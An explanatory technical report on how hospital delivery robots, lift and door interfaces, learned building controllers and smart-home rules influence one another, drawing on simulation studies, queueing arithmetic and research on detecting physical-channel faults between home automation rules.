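# How robots and learned controllers on a building network change the behaviour of other devices

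## Robots, learned controllers and the networks that join them to a building

Building automation is the use of networked sensors, controllers and software to run a building's equipment, mainly its heating, cooling, ventilation, lighting, doors and lifts. For decades this equipment responded to button presses, timetables and simple rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as starting a fan when the room passes 24 °C. Mobile robots and learned controllers have since joined the same networks. A robot that carries meals or blood samples needs doors to open and lifts to come. A learned controller, which is a program that chooses control actions using rules learned from data or trial and error, may adjust a cooling plant every few minutes. Both change what other devices do, sometimes unintentionally.

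Hospitals have adopted delivery robots. Quirke (2026), in *Schindler retrofits hospital for robots*, reports that the lift maker Schindler adapted a Swiss hospital so that robots could carry meals, linen, equipment and rubbish through it more easily. According to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds*, HCA Florida JFK Hospital uses robots from Relay Robotics to carry specimens, medicines and equipment.

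### The parts of a building network

Sensors measure things such as temperature, movement, smoke and door position. Each piece of equipment usually has a device controller, a small computer that reads a few sensors and drives a motor, valve or lock. The controller often works to hold a target value, called a set point. A thermostat with a set point of 21 °C, for example, opens the radiator valve below that temperature and closes it above. Lifts have device controllers too. Välikylä (2022) notes in a master's thesis, *Communication between collaborative mobile industrial robots and elevators*, that relays now run only the simplest lifts. Most use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), industrial computers that read input signals and switch outputs accordingly, or other computers.

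The building management system sits above the device controllers. It consists of the central software and controllers that run heating, cooling, ventilation and often lighting and alarms. It gathers readings, raises alarms for operators, and writes schedules and set points to the device controllers. *The Choreography of Automation*, a trade article, describes robots signalling to this system, which then calls the lift. The article gives no example of a building that works this way, and in the installations described below the robot software connects to lifts and doors separately. The two systems may still share information. Siemens lists a link that passes the status of KONE lifts, such as an outage for maintenance, to its own building platform.

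Robots also bring a fleet server, software that takes in jobs, assigns each one to a robot, and sends the robot its destinations. Much of the public documentation covers the Robotics Middleware Framework (RMF), open-source software that coordinates robots from different makers. OSRF, the robotics foundation that publishes the RMF handbook, describes lifts, doors and corridors as natural bottlenecks that several fleets must share. If a cleaning robot and a delivery robot both need one corridor, RMF can reroute the delivery robot or make the cleaning robot wait, depending on which task has priority.

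Lifts, doors and robots from different makers do not use a common language, so a network of this kind also needs gateways, which receive messages in one format and send them on in another. *Design Documents*, a set of notes for RMF installers, calls them "adapters" and points to ready-made ones for KONE lifts and Dormakaba doors. In the design in OSRF's *Doors*, the adapter also keeps track of the door's state and withholds any request that might close the door on a robot. A cloud interface is a gateway that a manufacturer runs on its own internet servers, which receive requests from the fleet server and forward them to the equipment.

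### One delivery, message by message

*Scalable and heterogenous mobile robot fleet-based task automation in crowded hospital environments* (2022), by a University of Tartu team, describes a delivery in enough detail to follow it from machine to machine. A TIAGo robot made by PAL Robotics carried blood samples from the intensive care unit of Tartu University Hospital to the hospital's laboratory. The route had two doors and no lift. The best step-by-step account of a robot using a lift comes from a factory in Helsinki that makes patient monitors, where Välikylä linked a MiR200 transport robot to two KONE freight lifts. The trip below combines the two accounts.

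A medical worker starts the job by pressing a button on a touchscreen fixed to the robot. The screen's controller sends a task request with the pickup and drop-off points to RMF, which runs on a separate computer. RMF sends back a loading request, and the screen displays a prompt to confirm that the samples are in the bin. The worker presses the button again, and the controller reports that loading is complete. RMF sends the robot navigation goals, which are places on its map that it should drive to, only after this report. The robot's own navigation software works out how to steer round people and trolleys on the way.

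The Tartu team built devices to open two hospital doors, one that opened to a key card and one that opened to a hand waved near a sensor, because the hospital had no central server that could open either. In each device, a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, drove a motor that swiped a card or moved a sheet of plastic past the sensor. When RMF sent a door request to the Raspberry Pi, the motor turned and the door opened as it would have for a nurse. The door's controller never received a message about a robot. The team did not regard this as a lasting solution because the devices ran out of power and the exposed card was a security risk.

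Suppose the laboratory is on another floor. At the Helsinki factory, the fleet server, not the robot, requests the lift. The request crosses the local network to an interface box, where a PLC turns it into a 24-volt signal on a wire to the lift controller. The first signal switches off the call buttons on the landings, so anyone else who wants the lift has to wait. The robot then waits until the lift has stood idle with its doors closed for a set time, a rough check that the car is empty. The buttons inside the car keep working in case someone is still in it. A floor call follows, and the lift controller moves the car and returns signals that give its position.

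When the lift doors open, the fleet server sends a signal that holds them open, and the robot drives in. The server then releases the doors and sends the destination floor. When the lift arrives, the server holds the doors again while the robot leaves, then gives up control so that the landing buttons work again. Välikylä divided the ride into eight steps and ordered ten rides on one of the lifts. Seven succeeded, and in the other three the lift never came to the robot's floor. He could not properly test the second lift because a software fault let through only one floor call after each restart.

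At the laboratory, RMF sends an unloading request to the touchscreen, a staff member removes the samples and presses the button, and the controller notifies RMF that the delivery is complete. No sensor checks the bin, so the button press alone marks the delivery as complete. The Tartu team showed that such a trip can work in a busy hospital and filmed one full run, but did not report how many trips the robot made or how many failed.

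### Wired lifts and cloud interfaces

In a wired connection each signal has one fixed meaning. The Helsinki lifts needed wires to send the robot the car's floor, whether the doors were fully open or fully closed, inspection and emergency modes, and a few other states. They also needed wires for the robot to call floors, hold the doors and switch off the landing buttons. The method suits older lifts, most of which still take wired inputs, but it adds hardware. Välikylä counted four devices that handled every signal between robot and lift. He thought a direct digital interface could reduce them to three or two, but he did not build one to test this.

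Lift makers now offer such interfaces through the cloud. *Otis shares the secrets to controlling elevators for robots* (Oitzman, 2025) is an interview with Nick Cope of the lift maker Otis, who contrasted the company's cloud service with the older arrangement of one lift wired to one robot. The service works with a group of lifts, accepts requests from robots of many makes, and can be added to Otis controllers up to about 30 years old. Cope said Otis had engaged with over 60 robot companies. If firefighters or a medical team take over a lift, the robot's software receives that status and can change its plan.

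The requests a robot can make vary by lift manufacturer. KONE's 2021 brochure *Interfaces ouvertes pour bâtiments intelligents* says a service robot can request a ride from one floor to another or call a lift from a landing. The robot's software can track the car's position, direction and doors, and whether the lift system has received, refused or completed the call. KONE ruled out priority rides, so the robot queues with everyone else. In Helsinki, by contrast, the robot took the whole lift out of public service for the length of its ride. Since publishing the brochure, KONE has connected its robot interface to lifts at Phenikaa University Hospital in Hanoi.

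Installations often combine cloud and wired connections. *Lift and Doors Integration* describes a library where RMF sends its lift request through Amazon's cloud messaging service to a server in the building. The server instructs a PLC, which operates the lift through electrical contacts. The lift also has a robot mode, in which the buttons on the landings and in the car have no effect once the passengers already on board have reached their floors.

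However a robot calls a lift, its software needs reliable information about the lift's state. *A Procedure for Taking a Remotely Controlled Elevator* describes a robot whose add-on device could call a lift but could not report which floor the car had reached. In two experiments the lift stopped on the way to pick up other passengers, and the robot mistook that stop for its destination. The standard RMF lift message, which ROS documents, guards against this mistake by including the current floor, door state, direction of movement and operating mode. It also records which session controls the lift.

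A robot can operate a lift without using the network. Schulze, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings*, gave their robot an arm so that it could use the controls meant for people. The lift controller cannot distinguish these floor calls from a passenger's.

### Learned controllers and fixed rules

One of the two most important kinds of learned controller in buildings is trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a numerical score. The program takes readings (room temperatures, weather, perhaps the number of people present), picks an action such as a new set point for the chilled water, and receives a score. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores in the long run. Early trials can be very bad, so engineers often do much of the training in a simulated building.

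A simple score for a cooling system might be:

score = −(energy used) − w × (degrees outside the comfort range)

The number w sets how much discomfort counts relative to energy use. Suppose one action uses 10 kilowatt-hours and leaves a room 1 degree too warm, while another uses 8 and leaves it 2 degrees too warm. With w at 4, the scores are −14 and −16, and training favours the first action. With w at 1, they are −11 and −10, and training favours the second. The engineer chooses w but does not choose the action directly. Anything the formula leaves out, such as noise or wear on a pump in the next plant room, does not affect which action training favours.

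The second kind uses a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage plausibly. Developers give the model a written list of device commands along with a request such as "the meeting room is stuffy". The model writes a command and its values as text, and ordinary software converts that text into a message to the ventilation system. The model may never have been trained on the building it controls. A reinforcement-learning controller usually adjusts a few numbers at regular intervals, whereas a language model can issue any command on its list in any order. The text it responds to may include messages from other machines.

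Many hospital robots use neither method to decide where to go or when to call a lift. Ten delivery carts at the La Jolla hospital of Scripps, a Californian hospital group, follow pre-programmed instructions for corridors and lifts while staff monitor them on tablets. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a hospital pharmacy service in which staff choose a department on a screen and the robot takes a pre-programmed route there. Newer robots can navigate more independently without any learning. Timmins (2023), in *Robots & Robotics in Hospitals*, a presentation for California's hospital building regulator, separates guided vehicles, which depend on magnets or tape along a set route, from autonomous mobile robots, which navigate freely by laser. A robot can plan its own path round a trolley with methods that an engineer wrote out in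 full, and a fleet server can pick the most suitable robot for a job by a fixed calculation. If a hospital's lifts become slower after robots arrive, the cause may be a fixed dispatch rule rather than a learned controller.

### Influence and its four routes

Influence is a change in one device's behaviour that would not have happened without another machine's action. If a lift stops at the third floor just after a robot calls it there, the robot did not necessarily cause the stop, since a passenger may have pressed the button first. Establishing influence therefore requires an estimate of how the device would behave if the other machine did nothing, as well as logs of what happened.

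One device can affect another by requesting shared equipment, as when a delivery robot calls a lift and the car leaves the floor where it would have waited. It can also act through a physical channel, a quantity such as heat, motion or sound that carries the effect of its action to another device's sensor. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner crossing a dark hallway can set off motion-sensing lights without sending them a message. A device can also change another's set point. When a controller lowers the target temperature for an office, the air conditioner's own controller runs the compressor for longer, and the effect lasts until something changes the target again. Finally, a device can send a message that another machine acts on. For example, a lift system reports that a car is out of service, and the fleet server sends its robots to a different lift.

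Requests and set points can also travel over a network as messages. A request specifies an action and a set point specifies a target, but a status message only reports a condition, and the receiving machine's own rules determine the response. One event can affect devices by several routes. For example, a robot sends a request to open a door, the open door lets warm air into a cooled room, and the room's thermostat reacts to the heat.

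Influence is intended when the people who set up the machine meant the other device to respond as it did, and unintended when the response is a by-product, as happened in the Helsinki factory. The robot there sensibly made an emergency stop whenever somebody walked too close, but the stop also cancelled every signal to the lift, including the one that held the doors open. A passer-by could therefore cause the doors to close in front of the robot. Once the stop cleared, the robot tried to drive in without signalling for the doors again.

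Malicious influence is a change somebody makes against the interests of the building's operator or occupants, for example by sending false floor calls through a hijacked robot. An observer can learn little from the route about whether influence is intended, unintended or malicious, because the same floor call can be a delivery, a software fault or an attack. The distinction is harder to draw for learned controllers because their designers choose a score or a list of commands, not the individual actions. If a controller gets a good score in a way that strains a neighbouring device, and nobody foresaw or wanted that strain, the influence is unintended, even though the controller did what its training rewarded.

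## Lifts and doors: how a robot's requests change service for everyone else

A robot with permission to call a lift can delay other people even when every call is correct and the lift works as designed. While the lift serves the robot, it is not available to a porter with a blood sample or a visitor on the fourth floor. The delay comes from the total number of requests, so no single request in the log looks wrong.

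### How ten robot trips can triple a wait

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from a real building. One lift serves 20 trips an hour, which begin at random moments. Each trip holds the lift for 1.5 minutes on average, counting the journey to the caller, the doors and the ride. The lift is therefore busy for 30 minutes in every hour, or half the time. For a queue of this kind,

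mean wait = (busy share ÷ idle share) × mean holding time

If a lift makes 20 trips an hour, averaging 1.5 minutes each, it is busy half the time and the mean wait is (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × 1.5 = 1.5 minutes. If robots add ten trips an hour of the same average length, the lift is busy for 45 minutes in the hour, or 75% of the time, and the mean wait becomes (0.75 ÷ 0.25) × 1.5 = 4.5 minutes. A 50% increase in trips therefore triples the mean wait for both people and robots.

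The formula assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that holding times vary widely, with many short trips and a few long ones. It also assumes that the lift serves calls one at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up and takes the stairs. Real lifts break several of these assumptions. A car can carry several people at once, which shortens waits, but calls bunch together at shift changes and visiting hours, which lengthens them. If every trip took exactly 1.5 minutes, both waits would be half as long, but robots would still triple them. The result depends more on how long each robot holds the lift. If each robot trip took 2.5 minutes, the lift would be busy for 55 minutes in the hour and the mean wait would exceed 20 minutes.

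The effect is smaller in groups of lifts that carry several people at once. Smith's 2018 simulation in *Robots, a New Class of Passenger* modelled a 25-floor Californian hotel with four lifts and 440 guests, where room-service robots were about to start work. Guests waited 36.1 seconds on average without any deliveries. One extra person making a delivery round trip every five minutes raised the average to 40.1 seconds, and a robot doing the same job raised it to 45.1. The robot added more delay because Smith assumed that it took 2.4 seconds to enter or leave the car, against 1.2 for a person, and used about twice the floor space. He had no observations to support either assumption. The margins of error on his averages are also about five seconds or more, as large as the difference between the robot and the person.

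### The Freiburg simulation

Hospital deliveries have deadlines, so a wait for a lift can make a delivery late. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) simulates a hospital where robots and human porters share lifts. It uses 33,079 transport requests that the University Medical Center Freiburg recorded on 92 dates, and 88% of the routes include a lift ride. The records include each request's time, origin and destination, but not its contents, urgency or deadline, or the number of porters on duty.

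Siwek and Świetlicka filled those gaps with assumptions. They assigned each request a type at random, in proportions taken from event counts in a demonstration set of hospital records. Specimens made up 84% of the mix, medicines 15%, and supplies and surgical instruments the rest. The mix is a scenario, not a measurement, because one laboratory record does not correspond to one trip. Every specimen was urgent and had to arrive within 25 minutes. They chose a roster of two porters at night, eight by day and seven in the evening to keep lateness within set targets. In the model, porters and robots shared two lifts, and each ride took 2.2 minutes plus a quarter of a minute per floor.

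A rule-based controller, with no learning in it, decided who took each request. It gave an urgent request to a robot only if three conditions held when the request arrived:

- a robot was idle;
- no porter was idle;
- the robot's estimated trip time fitted within the deadline.

A non-urgent request had to meet three more conditions. The porters' queue had to hold at least one job for every four porters on shift, the chargers and cleaning stations had to have no backlog, and one robot had to stay in reserve. Any request that failed a condition joined the porters' queue permanently.

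The controller allowed for busy lifts by lengthening its estimate of the robot's trip. It added the number of lifts in use to the number of waiting requests, divided the sum by the total number of lifts, and increased the estimate by 15% times the result. If a building has two lifts, both busy, and two requests are waiting, a 15-minute estimate rises by 30% to 19.5 minutes. This adjustment helps the robot meet its deadline but doesn't account for how long anyone else waits. Removing it barely changed overall lateness, from 7.25% to 7.17%.

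In the main experiment, porters working alone finished 6.60% of requests late or not at all. Two robots raised that share by 0.37 percentage points and lateness among urgent requests by 0.82 points, from a base of 3.79%. At Freiburg's rate of about 360 requests a day, the overall increase is a little more than one extra late delivery a day. Four robots did worse than two. The 95% interval for the overall increase, 0.26 to 0.49 points, covers random variation between runs but not possible errors in the assumptions.

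The robots made service worse because porters had to support them. Each robot trip saved a porter a walk, but porters had to load the robot, receive the goods, coordinate the handover, help with cleaning and rescue the robot after a failure. This support took 56.4 minutes a day per 100 beds, and the support jobs joined the same queue as the deliveries. Each support job was given the same urgency as the robot's load, so a call to load a specimen went ahead of a medicine delivery that was already waiting.

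The main experiment had no passengers in the lifts. When Siwek and Świetlicka added six passenger calls an hour, lateness rose from 6.50% to 14.80% with porters alone and from 6.95% to 15.69% with two robots. At twelve calls an hour, the figures were 33.32% and 34.86%. Passenger traffic increased lateness far more than the robots did, but the lateness added by the robots also grew from 0.45 to 1.54 percentage points as passenger calls increased. This fits the queue formula, in which an extra trip adds more delay when a lift is already busy. The published results cover late deliveries but not passengers' waits.

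Older runs in the same paper suggest the opposite. They compared porters alone with porters plus two robots, varying the number of lifts and the length of a ride. With two lifts, the robots cut the share of late requests by 2.27 percentage points when the basic ride took 1.2 minutes, by 7.23 points at 2.2 minutes and by 11.12 points at 4 minutes. With one lift, they made no clear difference at the shortest ride time. At 2.2 minutes they cut lateness by 12.3 points, but 87% of requests had been late without them, so the service was still unusable.

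The older model produced better results because support work took up no staff time in it. Siwek and Świetlicka added up the support minutes afterwards, so the robots acted as extra porters who never needed help. The roster was also thinner, at 112 staffed hours a day against 136 in the main experiment, which left more lateness for robots to remove. The older lift runs used a simpler dispatch rule as well, but that does not explain the reversal, because two robots under the newer controller also cut lateness in the older model, from 13.74% to 8.50%. Siwek and Świetlicka regard the older estimates as superseded. They changed the roster and the support work together, so their comparison does not show how much each contributed.

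In the older runs with two lifts, the mean lift wait ranged from 0.24 to 3.84 minutes with porters alone and from 0.33 to 6.55 minutes with robots. The robots made deliveries more punctual, but the queue for the lifts grew. A nurse or visitor would have waited longer without benefiting from the faster deliveries.

Siwek and Świetlicka later rebuilt the model so that porters and robots had to travel to each pickup. Across 2,160 runs, no dispatch rule gave a consistent gain, and the assumed number of lifts affected the results more than the robots did. With a large roster, porters without robots were late on 55.11% of requests when there were two lifts and 3.18% when there were four. With two lifts, the larger roster had less lateness than a smaller one, but its mean lift wait was longer, at 36.8 minutes against 24.5, because more porters set off at once and queued for the same lifts.

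These models treat all the lifts as one pool. They leave out individual cars, their direction of travel, the queue on each floor, and access through doors. Only the added-traffic runs include passengers. Siwek and Świetlicka had no observed delivery times to check the models against. The simulations can show how robots might harm or help a delivery service, but they cannot predict the size of the effect in Freiburg.

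### Measurements from working buildings

Field reports on robots in lifts mostly describe what the robots achieved. Elevator World's *Autonomous Robot Completes 110,000-Plus Elevator Rides* repeats a count by Diligent Robotics for its hospital robot Moxi, which presses lift buttons with an arm. The count shows that such rides are routine in some American hospitals, but it does not cover who waited for the lift during them. The review *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* found that published evidence on mobile robots in clinical laboratories is sparse and often comes from pilots or suppliers' case studies. It advises laboratories to check reported gains on their own sites.

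In *Human-facility interaction improving people's understanding of service robots and elevators*, Adachi and Kakio (2025), who work for the lift maker Mitsubishi Electric, asked 31 people to share a lift with a delivery robot in a working hotel in Okinawa that also serves as a test site. The doors closed an average of 42.5 seconds after they opened. In the illustrative queue above, that would use up nearly half of a 90-second trip before the car moved, and the robot would need another stop to get out. Adachi and Kakio do not report how long the doors took without a robot, or how long people on other floors waited. They found that spoken announcements made the delay feel shorter, while coloured lights beside the doors made it feel longer.

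### Who yields to whom

A priority rule determines whose call the lift answers next. In the illustrative lift, with 20 passenger trips and ten robot trips an hour, a rule can shift waiting between passengers and robots, but the average wait over all trips stays at 4.5 minutes.

| Rule | People's mean wait | Robots' mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
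| People first | 2.25 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Robots first | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

These figures assume that the lift finishes any trip in progress before applying the rule. Even when people have priority, a person waits 45 seconds longer than before the robots came, because some people call the lift just after a robot's ride has begun.

Lift systems differ in whether they give robots priority over people. A photograph in Siwek and Świetlicka's paper shows service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut with signs that read "Robot Has Priority". KONE's interface gives robots no priority rides. In the Okinawa trial, a passenger already waiting boarded first and the robot followed, and announcements then asked anyone else in the lift hall to stay out. *Reinforcement Learning based Voice Interaction to Clear Path for Robots* (2022) describes a robot trained to enter lifts efficiently,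 partly by asking people in its way to move, whereas earlier robots used fixed announcements.

Giving robots their own lifts avoids the conflict. *An optimization design proposal of automated guided vehicles for mixed type transportation* reports that the Río Hortega hospital in Valladolid opened in 2009 with six automated vehicles and lifts reserved for them. But an existing building may have no lift to spare, and reserving one leaves fewer for everyone else. Sharing can also make robots too slow to be useful. *Application of information-intelligence technologies in pharmacy intravenous admixture services* reports that at a Chinese hospital without a dedicated route, two delivery robots were far slower than people, and the hospital went on delivering most infusions by hand.

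### Deadlock

Changing the order of the queue does not resolve a deadlock, in which two machines each hold something the other needs and neither can let go. Suppose robot A rides to the third floor, where robot B is waiting directly in front of the doors. A needs the floor space where B is standing, and B needs the car that A occupies. Both robots have permission to use the lift, and both correctly stop for an obstacle. The fleet server holds the doors open for A, so the car is out of service on every floor.

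Doors can produce the same result. Some isolation rooms have a small lobby with a door at each end. If one robot in the lobby is waiting to enter the room while another behind the inner door is waiting to leave, and they have no space to pass, both stay where they are and block staff.

A deadlock happens only when four conditions hold together, so breaking any one of them is enough to prevent or end it. Only one machine can use each resource at a time, each machine keeps what it has while it waits, nothing can take a resource away from its holder, and the machines wait for each other in a circle. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) sorts the remedies into prevention, avoidance, and detection and recovery. For the two robots at the lift, prevention could be a fixed rule that robots always wait to one side of the doors. With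 avoidance, the fleet server would check the third-floor landing before letting A board, and delay the ride if B was in the way. With detection and recovery, the server would order B to back off if a timer showed that neither robot had moved for a minute. Avoidance and recovery both need software that tracks what each robot is waiting for, which two separate fleet servers may not do.

Müller tested learned controllers for this job in simulated warehouses and factories. They beat fixed rules in complex, crowded layouts, but fixed rules needed less computing power and remained competitive where robots had space to move. A lift landing is cramped, but a waiting spot beside the doors would prevent the case above without a learned controller.

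### What the standards settle

Singapore has a national standard for robots that use lifts and automatic doors, SS 713, *Data exchange between robots, lifts and automated doorways to enable autonomous operations* (Singapore Standards, 2025). It sets out the minimum data that robots and lifts must exchange, hardware requirements and safety considerations, for both digital and wired lift controls. It also covers communication during a fire evacuation or a power failure. SS 713 replaced TR 93, a 2021 reference of the same title. Changi General Hospital's robotics centre and the engineering firm HOPE Technik led the work on TR 93, according to the hospital's *driving automation in and beyond healthcare*. They wanted a robot to work with any model of lift or door.

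Such a standard spares robot makers from learning a new set of messages for every lift. Lifts will still differ, because each maker's system will keep some proprietary information, as Cope of Otis told Oitzman. The published scope of SS 713 does not mention who should go first or how many robot trips a lift can handle. TR 93 noted only that the lifts an owner connects to robots may be designated or mixed-use, and may carry passengers, cargo or both. So a lift could exchange every required message and still keep people waiting 4.5 minutes.

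Limiting a robot's speed for safety can lengthen the wait for a lift. In 2018 Smith had no speed limit written for robots in lifts, so he used the American lift code's rules for machines that load small goods lifts, which cap the kinetic energy of a moving load at 40 joules. To comply, a hospital cart robot with a total mass of 600 kilograms would have to slow from 0.76 to 0.365 metres a second, and would hold the doors for longer. Smith recommended a traffic study before robots start work in an existing building.

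## Effects that travel through heat, motion and sound

A lift call leaves a record of the request, but heat, motion or sound from a machine leaves only a sensor reading, such as 27 °C, that does not identify the machine. The reading may then trigger a rule that somebody wrote for another purpose.

The Tartu hospital team deliberately opened a door by moving a sheet of plastic past a sensor meant for hands. A robot can also trigger a sensor by accident. In *Roomba set off alarm*, debotto, a customer of the alarm maker SimpliSafe, wrote that a robot vacuum cleaner had set off the burglar alarm that morning. A forum administrator replied that the motion sensor detects heat sources moving through a room, and that a vacuum close enough to the sensor could have tripped it.

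### The vacuum and the patio door

Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities*, work through a more serious case. A house has a robot vacuum, a motion sensor and three automatic rules:

- When the owner sets the house to "away", start the vacuum.
- When the motion sensor detects movement, unlock the patio door and turn on the lights.
- When the motion sensor detects movement, set the heater to a chosen temperature.

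The two motion rules are meant for someone coming home. When the owner leaves and sets the house to "away", the vacuum starts, crosses the room and triggers the motion sensor as a person would. The patio door unlocks, the lights come on and the heater starts, although nobody is home. If another rule opens the windows when the room gets warm, the heater may cause them to open too.

Each rule is safe alone, and the fault appears only when they run together. The vacuum rule alone has the vacuum clean behind a locked door. The door rule alone unlocks the door when the owner walks in and keeps it locked while the house is empty. The heater rule alone warms the house for someone who has just arrived. The fault also depends on the layout, because the door stays locked if the vacuum never passes the sensor.

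An attacker could exploit the same fault. Someone who finds a flaw in the vacuum's app but has no access to the lock could start the vacuum and wait for the door to open. An attacker could also publish rules that each work as described and cause harm only when combined.

### Why the code does not reveal the link

A program can find some interactions between rules by reading their code. Suppose one rule turns on the lights when a sensor detects smoke, and another locks the door when the lights come on. Together they could trap people in a fire. The program can match the two rules because both name the same lights.

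The code for the vacuum rule refers only to the vacuum, and the code for the door rule refers only to the motion sensor and the lock, so neither shows that the vacuum can set off the sensor by moving through its range. Similarly, if one rule turns on a heater and another opens a window at a certain temperature, neither rule's code shows that the heater can cause the window to open.

Earlier tools filled this gap with approximations. IoTMon compared the wording of app descriptions, so it could link an air conditioner to temperature because the terms are related in meaning. This method does not estimate the size of an effect, so it can raise an alarm about an oven that gives off too little heat to make the window open. iRuler used fixed estimates, such as a heater that raises the temperature by 1 °C in eight hours. IoTSafe measured real devices, but it works while the house is in use, when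 a motion reading alone cannot show whether a person or a vacuum caused it.

### How IoTSeer models a house

Ozmen and colleagues built a tool called IoTSeer to find these faults in advance. The devices' effects can combine, and testing every combination physically would take too long. Fourteen devices form 91 pairs and 364 groups of three, and the result can also depend on when each device starts. IoTSeer instead measures the devices one at a time and then simulates the combinations.

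It begins with a small model for each command and each physical channel that the command affects. The model has two states, on and off, and an equation for the effect. For a heater or air conditioner, which moves air round the room, the equation is

rate of temperature change = T × q

where q is 1 when the device is on and 0 when it is off. T depends on the device's power and is positive for a heater and negative for an air conditioner. If T is 0.1 °C a minute, the heater warms the room by 2 °C in 20 minutes. The equation has no term for heat lost through the walls. A sensor's model contains the smallest change it can register, or the level at which it reports a detection.

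The tool then joins the models by connecting each command to the sensors that measure the channel it affects, and each sensor to the commands it can trigger under the rules. In the joined model, "vacuum on" leads to "motion detected", which leads to "door unlocked", even though no line of code contains that path.

The generic equations still need numbers from the actual house. IoTSeer turns on each device separately and records every sensor's readings. It then adjusts the device's value in the model, such as its heating power, until the simulated readings match the measured ones as closely as possible. If a device's effect on a sensor is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation, the tool removes that link. This work took seven hours for 14 devices. Ozmen and colleagues estimate that learning complete equations from measurements alone would have taken about 175 hours.

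The tool also needs a definition of a fault, because many physical effects are wanted. It is not a fault, for example, when an oven warms a kitchen until the air conditioner starts. IoTSeer labels each effect as intended or unintended according to the purpose of the rule that the effect triggers. It counts only people and intruders as intended causes for motion and sound rules, but accepts any source for most temperature, humidity, smoke and light rules. The owner can correct the labels. One group of safety rules forbids unintended effects, alone or in combination, from triggering an app. A second group sets requirements for particular devices, such as that the door is locked and the lights are off whenever the house is set to "away".

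Finally, IoTSeer searches for a sequence that breaks a safety rule. It chooses a start time for each device, runs the simulation and calculates how close the result came to a violation. For example, if a sound sensor reacts at 55 decibels (dB) and the loudest moment in a run is 52 dB, the margin is 3 dB. The search then tries other start times to shrink the margin. If two noisy machines overlap and the level reaches 56 dB, the margin is −1 dB and the tool reports the devices, rules and times involved. Someone can then test that sequence in the house. If the tool finds nothing after 100 attempts, it stops, but this does not prove that no such sequence exists.

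### Distance and combined effects

An effect usually weakens with distance. Light from a small source spreads over a larger area as it travels, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the brightness. For sound,

level at the sensor = level at 1 metre − 20 × log₁₀(distance in metres)

which means a drop of about 6 dB each time the distance doubles. Warmth from an oven also fades with distance, but a heater that blows air round a room affects all parts of it about equally.

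Effects that are each too weak to trigger a device can trigger it when combined. In a hypothetical example, a room is at 24 °C and its window opens automatically at 27 °C. One device warms the room by 1 °C and another by 2.5 °C. Either device alone leaves the room below 27 °C, so the window stays closed. Together they warm it to 27.5 °C, and the window opens.

An engineer who tested each device separately would have approved both. Testing them together on a cooler day could also miss the problem, because a room that starts at 23 °C reaches only 26.5 °C. The temperature may also never reach 27 °C if the first device switches off and the room cools before the second has warmed up, so IoTSeer varies the start times.

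Ozmen and colleagues' figures for their test house include a similar case with light. By the formula for light, a television 1.2 metres from the light sensor adds about 22 lux of illumination, and a bulb 1.4 metres away adds about 33. The sensor reacts at 50 lux, so neither sets it off alone, but together they reach 55. A rule meant to turn off the lamp in good daylight then turns it off because the television is on.

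Decibels do not add in the ordinary way, because the scale is logarithmic. Two equally loud machines are 3 dB louder together than one alone. The house had three appliances that could each run without reaching the sound sensor's threshold of 55 dB:

| Appliance | Level at 1 metre | Distance from sensor | Level at sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioner | 62 dB | 3.5 m | 51.1 dB |
| Washing machine | 55 dB | 1.8 m | 49.9 dB |
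| Dryer | 58 dB | 1.8 m | 52.9 dB |
| All three together | | | 56.3 dB |

Without the washing machine, the air conditioner and dryer reach a combined 55.1 dB, so close to the threshold that a small error in the distances would change the result.

### The test in a real house

Ozmen and colleagues, who presented their results at a computer security conference in November 2022, tested IoTSeer in a real house with 14 actuators (devices that act, such as heaters, lights and locks), six sensors and 39 apps, most of them single if-then rules from popular platforms. They found 16 violations. Five came from the vacuum's movement, which could unlock the door, start the heater, turn on a light, turn on the television and phone the owner. Noise from a waste disposal unit triggered three rules, and noise from the television triggered two. The three appliances in the table together triggered another three,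 and the bulb and television together produced one.

The last two violations involved temperature. In one, an air conditioner running at night cooled the house enough to trigger a rule that turned on a light while the house was in sleep mode. In the other, the vacuum's movement started the heater in an empty house, and the warmth turned on a light.

The researchers reproduced all 16 reported faults with real devices in the house. The simulation was less accurate about timing. A sequence through the heater took 56 seconds in the simulation and about 65 in the house. These trials could not reveal faults that the tool had missed.

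Earlier tools would have found far fewer of the 16 violations. IoTMon would have found two and raised 18 false alarms, IoTSafe would have found the same two without false alarms, and iRuler would have found none. Part of the gap arises because 14 of the violations break rules about unintended effects. Ozmen and colleagues introduced these rules, and the earlier tools did not have them. The false alarms are a clearer sign of weakness in IoTMon, since they concern effects too small to trigger anything in the house.

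Test results can also go out of date when devices are moved. When the researchers moved the television, the light sensor and the sound sensor, three of the physical interactions disappeared and two new ones appeared. The washing machine and the dryer could now each trigger the sound sensor by itself, because the sensor was closer to them. IoTSeer found both new interactions after it updated the distances, which it estimates from radio signal strength. Those estimates were wrong by 22.8% on average, and an error above 20% made the tool miss the washing machine, so an owner may need to measure some distances with a tape measure.

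### Later tools and simulated residents

Some later research deals with delayed effects. *TAPFixer* (2024) sorts harmful interactions into eight patterns, two of which involve slow physical channels. A heater that starts at six o'clock may not warm the room enough to trigger a second rule until seven, so a check made when the heater starts misses the interaction. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) uses deep learning to detect the same kind of fault. Its description of each device includes the physical channels the device can change, so a fan's entry covers temperature as well as its on, off and speed commands.

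*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) tested whether a language model could find the faults in 203 rules from a simulated building with 70 apartments. Of these rules, 88 were involved in a conflict. The model caught 42 of the 88 when given only the text of the rules, and 70 when also given a map of the rooms, the devices and what each device affects. The map includes the link between a vacuum and a motion sensor, which the rule text lacks. With the map, the model also wrongly flagged more of the 115 harmless rules, 20 instead of 14.

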